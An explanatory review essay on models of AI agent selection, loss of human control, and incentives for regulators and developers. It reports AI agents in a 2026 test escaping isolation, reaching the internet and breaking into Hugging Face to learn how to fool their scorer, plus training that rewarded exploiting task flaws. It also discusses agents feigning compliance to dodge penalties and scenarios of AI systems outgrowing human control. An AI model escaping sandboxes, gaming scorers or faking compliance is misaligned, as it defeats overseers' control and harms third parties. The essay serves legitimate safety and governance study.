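*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) asks when selection favours serving people if doing so always leaves an agent with fewer resources to copy itself. In the model, an aligned action serves people using some of the resources the agent could have used for copying, while a self-directed action puts all of them into copying. Both terms describe an agent's behaviour and imply nothing about what it wants.

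A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between three months and a year. In each generation, a shock hits all agents with probability p, and they leave copies only if someone restores them. The other quantities are:

- c, the cost of alignment, as a share of the copies an agent would otherwise leave in a normal generation;
- s, the targeting accuracy, which is the probability that people help an aligned agent (they help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s);
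- h_H, the number of copies an agent leaves after a shock if people help it;
- h_A, the number it leaves through the lineage's own ability to repair itself;
- m, the number of copies a self-directed agent leaves in a normal generation without a reward;
- B, the reward that people give in a normal generation to agents they choose to help, as a share of m.

Let f be the share of a lineage's agents that take the aligned action, and let r = 2s − 1. The number r is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. The lineage's growth rate is

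p · ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f · r · h_H] + (1 − p) · ln[m(1 + (1 − s)B + f(rB − c))].

A higher f increases the part before the plus sign, because more of the lineage survives a shock. It reduces the other part if the cost c is greater than the extra reward rB. If people give no rewards, the growth rate is highest when

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range.

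Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises with the probability of a shock and falls with the cost. Leakage is help that reaches self-directed agents by mistake, which gives them some of the protection without the cost. Substitution is the lineage's ability to repair itself, which makes human help less valuable.

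Suppose the shock probability is 2 per cent, alignment costs 5 per cent and targeting accuracy is 90 per cent. If the lineage cannot repair itself, the hedge is 0.40 and the leakage is 0.12, so selection favours an aligned share of about 28 per cent. If its repair capacity is 20 per cent of people's, the substitution term is 0.245 and the aligned share falls to about 3 per cent. The share reaches zero once the lineage's repair capacity exceeds about 23 per cent of people's.

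We can check the 28 per cent by following three lineages through 50 generations with one shock, assuming that h_H is 1. An entirely self-directed lineage keeps 10 per cent of its agents in the shock. A lineage with an aligned share of 28 per cent keeps 32 per cent. It grows about 1.4 per cent less in each normal generation, but still ends up 1.6 times as large as the self-directed one. A fully aligned lineage keeps 90 per cent, but it grows so much more slowly in normal generations that it ends up 27 per cent smaller than the self-directed one.

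Small errors in targeting make a large difference:

| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share without self-repair | Aligned share if self-repair is a fifth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 95% | 35% | 13% |
| 90% | 28% | 3% |
| 80% | 7% | 0% |

People therefore have to target correctly at least 78 per cent of the time to get any alignment when there is no self-repair, and at least 89 per cent of the time when self-repair is a fifth of their capacity. If self-repair exceeds about 41 per cent of their capacity, even perfect targeting produces no alignment.

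Rewards in normal generations are more reliable than rescue. With 90 per cent accuracy, an aligned agent's chance of a reward is 80 percentage points higher than a self-directed agent's. A reward of 6.25 per cent of normal yield therefore gives aligned agents an extra 5 per cent on average, which offsets all the yield they lose by being aligned. Selection then favours full alignment even if shocks are rare or the lineage can repair itself. In the example without self-repair, a reward of about 4 per cent is enough, because protection against shocks offsets the remaining loss.

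### Copies that act alike, and slow selection

The mixed lineage survives because some of its agents are aligned when a shock arrives. This requires copies to choose independently, which is doubtful because agents that run on the same model often respond similarly to the same situation. Lo and Zhao also analyse the opposite extreme, in which all copies in a lineage take the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. With the figures above and no self-repair, it favours none, but raising the shock probability from 2 to 2.3 per cent would make it favour full alignment.

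Selection for the mixed lineage is also slow. Its advantage over the self-directed lineage averages just under 1 per cent a generation, so it takes about 470 generations to grow from 1 per cent of agents to half, which is more than a century even at four generations a year. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the aligned share that selection favours.

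Until a shock occurs, aligned agents keep losing share to their competitors. If the chance of a shock is 2 per cent in each generation, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 generations pass without one.

Learning could speed this up. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how quickly a population adjusts after its environment changes. Removing 99 per cent of the shortfall in growth takes about 145 generations through selection alone, 22 if copies inherit what earlier agents learned, and about six if agents also search for better behaviour. But faster adaptation would also help a lineage find ways to manage without people.

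### Benefits that every lineage shares

Even when agents depend on people, selection does not favour those that keep people healthy and prosperous if people help agents at random. Suppose one lineage improves public health, and the larger and richer human population can then restore twice as many agents after a shock. Every lineage gets the same additional help, but only the one that improved public health used resources to do so. Its fitness rises by no more than the average, so its share of the agent population still falls.

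The general benefit matters only if people also target their help. In the example, doubling human repair capacity would cut the relative importance of self-repair from a fifth to a tenth and raise the aligned share from 3 to about 15 per cent.

This result resembles Hamilton's rule in biology. Under that rule, helping others at a loss to oneself can spread among animals if the benefit to the others, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. Relatedness matters because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. In Lo and Zhao's model, the condition for full alignment is that r · B is at least c, so accurate targeting takes the place of relatedness.

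Commercial agents are a difficulty for the model because the person who restores one is usually its owner. If an unchecked sales agent earns more than a cautious one, its owner will probably restore it first, however badly it treats outsiders. From the public's point of view, targeting accuracy would then be below one half, which Lo and Zhao's assumptions exclude.

### Agents that need less help

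Even accurate targeting can stop working if agents become less dependent on people. In the example without self-repair, a lineage that uses 1 per cent of its normal yield to serve people gains protection equivalent to 16 per cent of human repair capacity. If putting the same 1 per cent into backup systems gave more protection than that, selection would favour backups and no service at all. The change is abrupt because, once backups give more protection for the same yield, a lineage gains nothing by dividing its yield between the two.

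Growth in the number of agents can have a similar effect even if technology does not improve. Suppose a lineage's self-repair capacity is 2 per cent of the human help available to each agent. If the total amount of help stays fixed while the number of agents grows more than elevenfold, self-repair passes the 23 per cent limit and selection no longer favours alignment. This applies to help that agents have to share, such as technicians' time, but not to software patches, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

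### Why people may stop targeting

Before people can help the right agents, someone has to find out how the agents behaved. That takes effort, and people who made no effort may still benefit, in which case targeting is a public good.

Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target their help and those who help at random. If both groups benefit equally from aligned agents, those who target carry an extra burden and become a smaller share of the population each generation. In the example, if those who target choose correctly 90 per cent of the time and lineages have no self-repair, at least 69 per cent of people have to target before selection favours any alignment, and one more person targeting makes no difference below that level.

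Targeting can also spread if the people who do it keep some of the benefit. Once enough people target, agents become more aligned, the private benefit of targeting grows, and more people do it. A company that runs thousands of agents might be in this position, since it would keep much of the benefit of checking them.

In the model, these habits spread through human reproduction, which would take many generations. But leaving the checking to others would spread much faster among firms, because they can copy a competitor's cheaper methods within months.

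### Penalties and apparent compliance

People can also restrict agents they judge to be self-directed, as breeders do with unwanted animals. If their judgement is perfect, selection favours compliance whenever the penalty is greater than the competitive disadvantage of being aligned. But if evaluations are unreliable, compliant agents are sometimes penalised by mistake. Other agents may try to look compliant, or to spread through channels that people do not control.

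In Lo and Zhao's model, agents that pretend to comply escape the penalty completely. Harsher penalties therefore hurt only compliant agents, which are punished for their mistakes, so beyond some point selection favours pretence. The assumption that pretence always works is extreme. If evaluators sometimes detected it, harsher penalties would hurt pretenders as well.

Alignment that depends on penalties also fades when the penalties end, unless people keep giving aligned agents an advantage. If alignment reduces growth by 5 per cent per generation and people help agents at random, a fully aligned lineage shrinks by about 92 per cent relative to a self-directed one over 50 generations without a shock.

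### Whether the favoured share is enough

Selection may favour some alignment but less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down. If equal amounts of the two have equal and opposite effects, and the influence of AI can grow without limit, people need at least half of the activity to be aligned, well above the 28 per cent in the example. If the aligned share is below the required level and agents can outgrow the human population without human help, that population eventually shrinks towards zero. If agents cannot repair themselves at all, the human population can't shrink to zero, because the agents lose the people who restore them and their numbers collapse too.

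These population results are much weaker than the formula for the aligned share. The model is in reduced form, so it assumes the effects of AI on the size of the human population instead of deriving them from production, income or political decisions. It gives no reason to expect a particular size for either effect.

Both papers are preprints from November 2026, and neither estimates its parameters from data on real agents. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming no self-repair, no rewards and AI influence that can grow without limit. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9 per cent of these combinations and enough alignment for people in 2.4 per cent. A reward of 20 per cent of normal yield raised the 2.4 per cent to 36 per cent. When self-repair was a tenth of human capacity and there were no rewards, selection favoured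 no alignment in 95 per cent of cases.

Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes. The shock probability is especially uncertain, because no one has a record of failures that would have eliminated every agent that people did not restore.

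## From changed agents to loss of human control

Selection can fill a market with agents that cut corners or mislead customers, but people may still be able to get rid of them. People lose control once no party able to stop the agents would gain by doing so alone. Governments count as parties, so people still have control if a government could switch off a whole industry's agents at once and would benefit from it.

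The test applies only to agents that people have good reason to stop. Nobody would gain by turning off a working water supply, but this doesn't mean people have lost control of it. People might also manage without direct control of AI systems, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could then keep control of the things it cares about.

A passenger who cannot fly a plane can still decide where to travel because the airline wants her fare. She would lose that kind of control if the airline no longer needed passengers.

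### When a firm cannot go back

The wholesaler's purchasing agent favours certain suppliers for no good reason. If this costs the firm 5 a period, and the firm values income one period later at 95 per cent of income today, ending the loss is worth 5 / (1 − 0.95), or 100. While the human buyers still work there, replacing the agent might cost 20, so the owner would do it. Once they have left, it might cost 200, so she would keep the agent.

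She could keep a few buyers in reserve. If they let her replace the agent for 20, she gains a net 80 whenever a fault of this size appears. But they cost 3 a period, so if the chance of such a fault is below 3.75 per cent a period, even a careful owner would let them go.

She may also find few trained buyers to hire later. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people and firms have less reason to invest in skills for work they expect AI to take over, so those skills can become scarce before the agents are good enough to replace them.

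A firm that keeps its staff may still stop letting them make the final decision. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Zhong in which a decision passes along a chain, and each participant may correct an error or introduce one. A participant's score is the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, and whoever has the highest score should decide last. A person who corrects 60 per cent of errors and introduces new ones 2 per cent of the time scores 30. An agent that corrects 70 per cent but introduces errors 10 per cent of the time scores 7, so the person should check the agent. If a later agent still corrects 70 per cent but introduces errors only 2 per cent of the time, it scores 35 and should check the person instead.

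### When trading partners use agents too

Returning to human staff is even harder when suppliers and customers also use agents. Suppose that, years after an industry adopted agents, firms discover a fault that costs each of them 8 per period. A firm that returns to human staff avoids this loss but pays 2 more in wages. It also loses 20y in business, where y is the share of its trading partners that still use agents and expect instant replies.

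If all of a firm's partners use agents, going back to working without them costs the firm 22 and saves it 8. If none of its partners use agents, going back costs 2 and still saves 8. The firm breaks even when y, the share of its partners using agents, is 0.3, so going back pays only after more than 70 per cent of them have done so. No firm gains by going first, although each would be better off by 6 if they all went back.

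A regulator could solve this problem with a single order, because once all firms had gone back to their earlier agents, none would want to use the faulty ones again. But in the market where unchecked agents return 105 and cautious ones return 100, firms would start switching back to unchecked agents as soon as the regulator stopped monitoring them.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents a fictional scenario of how this kind of dependence might end. In it, software takes over the management of companies, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without anyone else. They stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and auditors lose the records they need.

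Meanwhile the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. Even the boards cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for too many basic needs to shut them down. Eventually people run out of farmland, drinking water and other resources that they need but machines don't.

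In Critch's variations, software might replace engineers before managers, or banks might automate and keep up with the companies. In the version with automated banks, governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Governments find that they could shut the companies down only through something like a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

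Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front. Correcting one company's agents would not change the outcome, because another company would take its place. He therefore thinks it is necessary to ease the competitive pressure as well as improve individual agents.

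This is a story rather than a model, and it omits that a company whose agents faithfully served its shareholders would keep paying them, and that shareholders need food and water. These payments need not slow the company's growth much. If companies earn 10 per cent a period, one that reinvests everything grows by 10 per cent, and one that gives people 1 per cent of its earnings grows by 9.9 per cent. Companies that reinvest everything would need about 5,050 periods to go from 1 per cent of all capital to half. If the other companies gave away half their earnings, this would take only about 99 periods.

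Supervision may cost a company more than such payments do. A board that insists on approving decisions slows its company down, so the board may tell its agents to consult it less, while wishing that other boards would tell theirs to consult them more. Each agent then does what its board asked, but the boards still lose track of what their companies are doing. This makes the early part of Critch's story more plausible than its ending.

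### When institutions no longer need people

Governments could still step in at this point, if they had reason to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI replaced most human labour, people would lose wages, and with them much of their influence as customers.

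In the milder outcome, people live well but control less of the economy. If their income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, the share of spending they direct would fall from all of it to a tenth. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and markets stop supplying some necessities. Although the economy would look rich, people's consumption would then be close to zero, the level in Ely and Szentes's model.

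States similarly depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. Automating the police and military would also replace people who might refuse an order.

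A government's financial interest in restricting AI agents could change if its tax revenue shifted from wages to AI profits. Suppose a restriction would raise revenue from wages by 10 per cent and cut revenue from AI profits by 20 per cent. A government that collects 80 units of revenue from wages and 20 from AI profits would gain 4 units from the restriction. If it collected 20 from wages and 80 from AI profits, it would lose 14.

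Culture matters because it affects whether people object. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideas used to depend on people to survive, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep harmful ones in circulation.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers a more hopeful view of politics, arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI even if AI systems control much of the economy. Governments could also tax AI income and give the money to people who lose their jobs.

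Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution of this kind moves the problem elsewhere, because citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the state than citizens who fund it. This is a serious difficulty, but rentier states are weak evidence for what would happen in a country that already had free elections when the new revenue arrived. Voters there could demand the restriction in the example even though it costs the treasury 14.

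*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes the argument about dependence. People can secure the share of resources they need only while the value of an AI's dependence on them, plus what the AI would lose in a conflict, exceeds that share. For example, if people need 10 per cent of resources, the AI's dependence is worth 8 per cent and it would lose 5 per cent in a conflict, the total of 13 per cent is enough. If dependence falls to 3 per cent, the total falls to 8 per cent and people can no longer secure the share they need.

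According to this argument, economic growth does not remove the problem, because an AI that does not care about people has no reason to give them even a small part of a huge economy. It might leave them alone, but only if it does not want their resources. The argument assumes that AI bargains for itself. Agents that still carried out their owners' wishes would care about at least some people, and the question would be which people they cared about.

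### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without much opposition, whereas he expects people to organise and fight over AI well before then. He also stresses that expectations can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

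Expectations could help the firms in the trading example escape in the same way. If each firm believed that more than 70 per cent of its partners were about to return to human staff, each would have reason to return too, and the belief would come true. A public campaign or a credible announcement by a few large firms might be enough to create that belief.

Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. States with AI surveillance might also stop protests before they grew. Neither side estimates how quickly opposition would build compared with dependence on AI. The timing matters because a strike puts strong pressure on an employer only while the employer still needs the strikers.

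### Owners, accounts and large firms

In the near term, the owners of AI agents are human and can replace an agent that loses them money. The loss will usually appear in the accounts eventually. This is a safeguard against agents that harm their owners, but accounts leave out harm to outsiders and do not show how dependent a firm has become on its agents. For example, when the wholesaler's buyers left, its accounts showed only lower wage costs.

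Selection between firms would also be weaker in a market with few competitors. In the earlier example, a firm that dropped human review saved 10 a period and kept customers worth another 6 who would otherwise have left for cheaper rivals. If the firm bears 80 per cent of the cost of failures, its expected loss from dropping review is 12. A firm with rivals would drop review because it gains 16, but a monopolist would keep its reviewers because it would save only 10.

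AI agents may make large firms more common. Hadfield and Koh note that human firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and need incentives to work, limits that may not apply to agents. A firm can also share what one agent learns with all its other agents, which favours firms that run many. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, when the cost of organisation falls, an economy of many specialised firms can abruptly become one with a few large firms, each active in many industries.

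But customers of a dominant firm have few alternatives. If switching suppliers costs a customer 200, then at the discount used for the wholesaler, its current supplier can charge up to 10 a period more than a rival before switching saves the customer money. The firm's managers may also keep selecting agents on measured results, even without competitive pressure. The firm's owners could still stop the agents, but only a handful of people would then have that power, and the public would have lost it.

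A flaw in a widely copied agent could also hit many firms at once, whatever their size. Hadfield and Koh mention the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

Economists can work out what follows from assumptions like these, but not yet how likely the outcomes are. Models of how failures spread usually start from a full description of how each participant learns and decides, and Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody has such a description for AI agents. Even slight differences between agents and people could have large effects once many agents interact. Hadfield and Koh think the outcome depends on design, because people can still choose which agents and institutions to build.

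### Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026

AI agents have already acted against their developers' intentions on a large scale, though not in a market. In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and in July broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

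OpenAI let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

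The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway, while others refused to take part.

The researchers spent only six days investigating at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the incident is weak evidence of how often commercial agents would behave this way.

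Training had rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the task's set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. In its technical report, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

In terms of the Price equation, this is a change in the copying term. No firm had copied these agents because they earned more than others, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The incident is therefore not evidence that market selection produces agents that exceed their mandate. The market could still play an indirect role, since OpenAI values persistence for complex tasks and persistence contributed to the attack. If customers pay for persistent agents, developers have a reason to train for persistence,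 but nobody has measured this effect.

An opinion piece in Social Europe sees the incident as a sign of a wider danger, a system in which "no actor has sufficient incentive to preserve collective control". OpenAI did have sufficient incentive, though it acted late. On 27 June, its staff traced an alert to the agents' activity but saw no need to stop the test. After another alert on 19 July, the company began shutting the agents down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model.

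OpenAI still had control by the test of who would gain from stopping the agents, although for weeks it had not understood what they were doing. It could stop them and lose only research time, because no customer relied on their work. Stopping them would have been far more disruptive if they had been handling a thousand companies' orders and payments.

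## Rules and incentives that change which agents succeed

Stopping agents becomes expensive once customers depend on them, so many proposed rules are meant to influence which agents firms copy and keep before that point. These rules would change how much an agent earns for its owner or how fast it can spread.

### Liability and insurance

In the supervision example, a firm saves 10 a period by dropping human review and creates an expected loss of 15. If the law makes it pay for half of the damage, its expected cost is 7.5, so it drops review. If its share is 70 per cent, the cost is 10.5, so it keeps its reviewers. A court can cause this change without understanding the agent if it can establish the damage and who caused it.

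But a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and even full liability is too weak once rivals have dropped review and cut their prices. Damages would then have to exceed 1,600 to make the first firm restore review. Once its rivals had restored it too, damages above 1,000 would be enough.

Liability also affects selection only weakly because it falls on so few firms at a time. In any period, 99 out of 100 firms without review pay nothing and have 10 more to spend on growth than firms with reviewers, so they look worth imitating. Compulsory insurance turns the rare loss into a regular cost. An insurer that knows which firms review their agents' work can charge the others 15 more each period, which leaves each of them 5 worse off than a firm with reviewers. Insurance also covers damage that the firm could not pay for.

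However, the insurer has to know which firms review properly. Suppose it gives a discount of 15 to firms it judges to have proper review, and its judgement is correct with probability s. Reviewing then raises a firm's expected discount by 15(2s − 1), which exceeds the 10 that review costs only if s is above about 83 per cent.

A government that buys AI services could reward careful agents directly, but it faces the same difficulty. If unchecked agents earn 5 more than cautious ones, a bonus for passing an evaluation must exceed 6.25 to favour cautious agents if the evaluation is 90 per cent accurate, and 25 if it is 60 per cent accurate. A larger bonus also gives developers more reason to train agents to pass the evaluation, which may make it less accurate.

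Costs and bonuses applied to a whole firm may not affect which agents it chooses. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) splits the selection term of the Price equation into competition between firms and selection among the people and AI agents inside each firm. A firm could pay high premiums for years while each of its departments kept copying its best-earning agent. The premiums would then work only by shrinking the firm, unless managers charged each department for the risk it created.

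### Audits and disclosure

Insurers and public buyers need someone who can assess agents reliably. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills meant to help with this. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reports. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first framework of its kind in the United States for independent assessments of AI safety risks (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are signed, unless they set another date (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

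An assessment affects selection only if buyers, insurers or courts act on it. They also need to know that it applies to the specific agent they are dealing with. Since firms can change prompts at any time, they may learn little about the agent from a certificate for its underlying model. Repeated or unannounced checks would help, but they cost more.

Publishing an agent's details also informs its owner's rivals, and pricing agents might keep prices high more easily if they could read each other's instructions. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains that AB 325, in force since January 2026, extends California's antitrust law to algorithmic pricing, which addresses part of this problem. An auditor could also examine the instructions in private and publish only whether the agent passed, which would warn customers without revealing the instructions to competitors.

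Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Whether a regulator uses such powers depends on its own incentives.

### When regulators turn lax

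*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Members of each population imitate its more successful members. The regulators can be private audit firms with their own profits to consider.

In the paper's main example, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and a strict regulator takes 1.5 from a developer it catches breaking the rules. The regulator receives 4 in funding when a user adopts. Enforcement costs it 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5. If x is the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who are strict, following the rules changes a developer's payoff by

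1.5 · x · z − 0.5.

When every user adopts AI, developers earn more by being safe if more than a third of regulators are strict. But a strict regulator always earns less than a lax one, because both receive the same funding and only the strict one pays for enforcement. Strict regulators therefore disappear, and then safe developers do too, however large the fine. People keep using the unsafe systems if they are still of some use, and stop using AI if the systems do more harm than good.

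Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers only partly helps. Suppose the reward is 2, or 1.5 after the cost of punishment. If every user adopts, enforcement benefits regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. When fewer are, regulators enforce less, unsafe developers multiply, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Simulations by Alalawi and colleagues show such cycles.

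Averaged over a cycle, a third of developers are unsafe. Doubling the fine would not change this share, but fewer strict regulators would be needed to deter developers, so the average share of strict regulators would fall from a third to a sixth. A larger reward for regulators would reduce the share of unsafe developers. If the reward left regulators 5 after the cost of punishment, that share would average 10 per cent, though no reward would bring it to zero.

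Users can break the cycle if they adopt only systems whose regulator has a good reputation, since a lax regulator then loses its funding. If all developers are safe, being strict brings a regulator 4x in funding, where x is the share of users who choose this way, and costs it 0.5. Strictness therefore pays once x exceeds an eighth. The threshold is the same if the remaining users adopt regardless of the regulator. But if enforcement costs 5, strictness does not pay even if every user chooses this way, because the funding is at most 4. Users then go without AI, including systems that would have been somewhat useful to them. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI systems and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

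Users also need to find out which regulators are strict. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a fourth population, commentators, who can act as watchdogs over regulators. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose how often to check its system, but weak enforcement still allows unsafe strategies to persist or even dominate.

### Paying private regulators

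Governments could also require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators that compete with one another. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how a government should pay these regulators. In its model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies see this decision and then choose how safe to be.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can drive good regulators out of business, because they deter the unsafe behaviour that would earn them the bounty. Suppose the bounty is 3 and good methods cost a regulator 1 per company. If companies behave safely whenever they face a good regulator, that regulator catches nobody and loses 1 per company, while a poor regulator that detects nothing breaks even.

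Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The good regulator then earns 3 − 1 = 2. The poor one attracts unsafe companies and loses its payment whenever the government discovers what it missed. With these figures, the government has to discover more than a third of such failures for good methods to be more profitable. It therefore still needs its own inspectors, though far fewer than if it examined every company.

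### Over-regulation and voluntary commitments

Effective detection can change the outcome of the race between developers described earlier. Suppose the risk of disaster is again 60 per cent, but regulators catch half of all unsafe teams and make them stop. In a simplified version of Bova and colleagues' model, the average earnings per round become:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
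|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe team | 30 | 22.5 |

A team now does better by acting safely, whatever the other team does. At this level of risk, catching about a quarter of unsafe teams would be enough to make safe behavior spread.

However, with a detection rate of one half, safe conduct spreads whenever the risk is above 24 per cent, even though teams do better by taking risks of up to 33 per cent. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) calls this over-regulation. It is hard to avoid because the risk of a new technology often becomes clear only after people have widely adopted it.

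But if a disaster also harmed outsiders by the equivalent of 50 a round, risk-taking would benefit society only up to a risk of 25 per cent, and nearly all of the apparent over-regulation in the example would be justified.

Han and colleagues propose letting each team offer, before the race, to follow safety procedures. If both teams agree, the commitment binds them both. The other team or an outside institution can slow down a team that breaks the commitment. Teams that never commit face no penalty.

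At intermediate levels of risk, the most successful strategy in the simulations is to commit, keep the promise if the other team commits too, and punish cheats. If the other team refuses to commit, teams using this strategy also skip the safety procedures. The strategy spreads because teams willing to commit lose nothing against refusers and gain when they meet each other. With the earlier payoffs and a risk of 60 per cent, two committed teams earn 50 each, while a committed team that meets a refuser earns 30, the same as each refuser earns when two meet.

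At a risk of 20 per cent, two teams that refuse to commit earn 60 each, and commitment dies out. If commitments cost nothing and teams gain nothing by cheating, the outcome changes at a risk of 33 per cent, the point where safety starts to benefit the teams. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk.

Cheats are a serious weakness of the scheme. A team that promises safety and then breaks its promise earns 60 against an honest one. If an institution can cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 times the safe speed to 0.5 times, the cheat loses the race. But in the simulations, some cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat. Commitments also don't protect outsiders. In the example where a disaster harms them, society would benefit from safety when the risk is between 25 and 33 per cent, but the teams would have no reason to commit.

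Han and colleagues also discuss the Windfall Clause, under which developers promise to share a large part of the prize with society. This would spread the benefits, but it would not necessarily slow the race. Giving away 80 per cent of the prize reduces every figure in the teams' calculation by the same proportion, so skipping safety is still more profitable unless ordinary income outweighs what is left of the prize.

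Sharing the prize equally between the teams would have a larger effect. An unsafe team facing a safe one would then earn 30 instead of 60, less than the 50 it could earn by being safe too. But a shared prize would also give each team less reason to develop anything, and competitors that pool their profits may violate antitrust law.

### Tests with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a similar race. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The winner's chance of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

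This maximum works somewhat like liability, because it determines how much a player can expect to lose by taking risks. Raising it from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. But in the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

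Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these last analyses in advance, so the findings need confirmation. If they hold for companies, a rule that restrains all competitors at once may do more than a heavier penalty on each one.

The results also suggest caution about the thresholds in evolutionary models. With strong selection, the model of this race predicts unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. A version with weak selection and much more random behaviour fits the human data better. The race models are therefore more reliable for predicting whether a rule will increase or reduce unsafe choices than for deciding how large a fine should be.

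Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. People averaged 56 per cent. The level of risk best predicted the choices of two Gemini models, while the rival's last move best predicted those of Claude Sonnet 5. If companies let agents decide how much safety work to do, the same fine might therefore affect one company's agent and hardly affect another's.

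It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Whether the background story affected the model's choices depended on which letter stood for "safe", although swapping the letters did not change the game.

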